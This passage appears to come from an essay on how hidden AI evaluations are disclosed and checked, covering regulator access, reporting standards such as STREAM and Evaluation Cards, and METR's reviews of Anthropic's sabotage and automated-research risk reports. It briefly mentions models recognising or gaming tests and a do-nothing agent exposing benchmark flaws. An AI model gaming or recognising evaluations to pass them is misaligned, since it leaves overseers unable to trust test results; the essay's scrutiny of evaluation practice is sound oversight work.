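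Disclosure to a regulator, unlike publication, lets officials read hazardous tasks without releasing them to attackers and compare companies' confidential reports. But only a few people see the material, and they may lack the time or expertise to examine every grader. Scientists, customers and competitors still cannot test a disputed claim themselves, and if the regulator gives no reasons for its decision, they have little to examine.

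NIST's January 2026 guidance on automated benchmarks suggests good practice but does not require disclosure. The UK institute tests companies' models by agreement and is not a regulator either.

### Reporting standards that leave out the tasks

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is for people who have to describe a test without publishing it. METR (2025), whose staff contributed, summarises it as the information companies should share to demonstrate the rigour of their evaluations, with a current focus on chemical and biological weapons. Under the standard, reports should state what threat a test addresses, how many items it contains, how the evaluator graded the answers and how the evaluator got the best performance out of the model. They should also include a comparison, such as human performance, and explain how the results support the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz asked for a similar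 explanation of Anthropic's biology exercise.

STREAM asks for an example item, which could be a problem for a test with hazardous content. A company could write a harmless example of the same form and difficulty, but readers would have to trust that it is typical of the real items, much as they have to trust that a public sample of a benchmark matches the hidden set.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026, presents a framework for AI evaluations in general. The framework is based on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations, and it has five parts: design, preparation, execution, later use, and publication. The preparation part covers held-out material, contamination, and whether models can recognise or game the test, while the part on later use covers who can get the data. An evaluator can therefore explain what is secret, why,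 and how this disadvantages outsiders, without revealing any tasks.

Reuel and colleagues also record which measurement a score refers to. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH traces back to Artificial Analysis's run of an advanced subset of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. For a hidden test, such a record could specify the version and subset, so that readers would not compare scores on different secret tasks.

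The software applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers 0.0%. The software collects records from existing databases, so a company may have published the missing information elsewhere, such as in a long PDF. Even so, a reader who wants to compare results would have to find it.

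Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. For the rest, readers must rely on a single party's report, whether or not the tasks are public. Where the researchers could compare organisations, results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from harnesses or settings rather than mistakes. The compared cases may also be unrepresentative, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result.

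METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. These qualities matter more when an evaluator works in secret, because readers have to judge the evaluator as well as the evaluation.

### Evaluators whom the laboratory admits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make outside testing mandatory for the leading laboratories and place evaluators inside them. He also called for the government to have the power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", which usually means rules or regulators that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

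Requirements that large laboratories can easily afford might keep smaller competitors out, which is an objection to the cost of the rules and who bears it. Evaluators might also come to depend on the companies they examine. METR's work, which companies currently allow voluntarily, provides some evidence about this risk.

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to models. It also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so the same group may test a company's model, help to write the reporting standards and advise the regulator. Any blind spot METR has could affect all three, though this doesn't show that METR is biased.

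Disclosure also depends on the terms of each project. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release without payment, using Anthropic's interface and some information the company supplied. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, but the public can't see what changed. The observations date from 23 September but were published on 9 November, the day Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model, so outsiders couldn't have used them to question the decision to release it.

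An evaluator in this position can still criticise its host. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR published an updated review but recommended that people read the first.

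People who had only the published survey summary would have had little chance of noticing the miscounted response, but METR also had non-public material. The best argument for admitting evaluators is that at least one competent reader can then examine evidence that a company would never release to everyone.

The company still influences what outside reviewers examine. For a separate review of sabotage risks, METR (2026) received Anthropic's full report and judged its redactions against four criteria, including their scope. The report on automated research relied heavily on non-public evidence but had no specific redactions to judge. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can therefore avoid a debate about redactions by leaving the material out of the report from the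 start.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved the most access, but also the most evidence withheld from the public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and its agreement allowed it to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is a considerable improvement on FrontierMath, where a contract had kept even the funding secret. People could also use METR's conclusions to challenge Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, to argue that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed a threshold for automated research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot check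 which one is right.

An evaluator chosen by a laboratory can therefore substitute for some public access to confidential evidence, but not for public scrutiny as a whole. People with a different agent or purpose often find faults in an environment by trying something its builders did not think of, as with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. A small team inside a laboratory will try fewer things, and it has to work with the company again if it wants to see the next model.

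A law could make evaluators less dependent on the company they evaluate by letting a public body appoint them and preventing the company from dismissing them. It could also let the evaluators choose which tests to inspect, publish their disagreements without the company's approval, and send redacted evidence to a second group for an independent judgment. Making the position mandatory would not be enough if the company could still choose who fills it.
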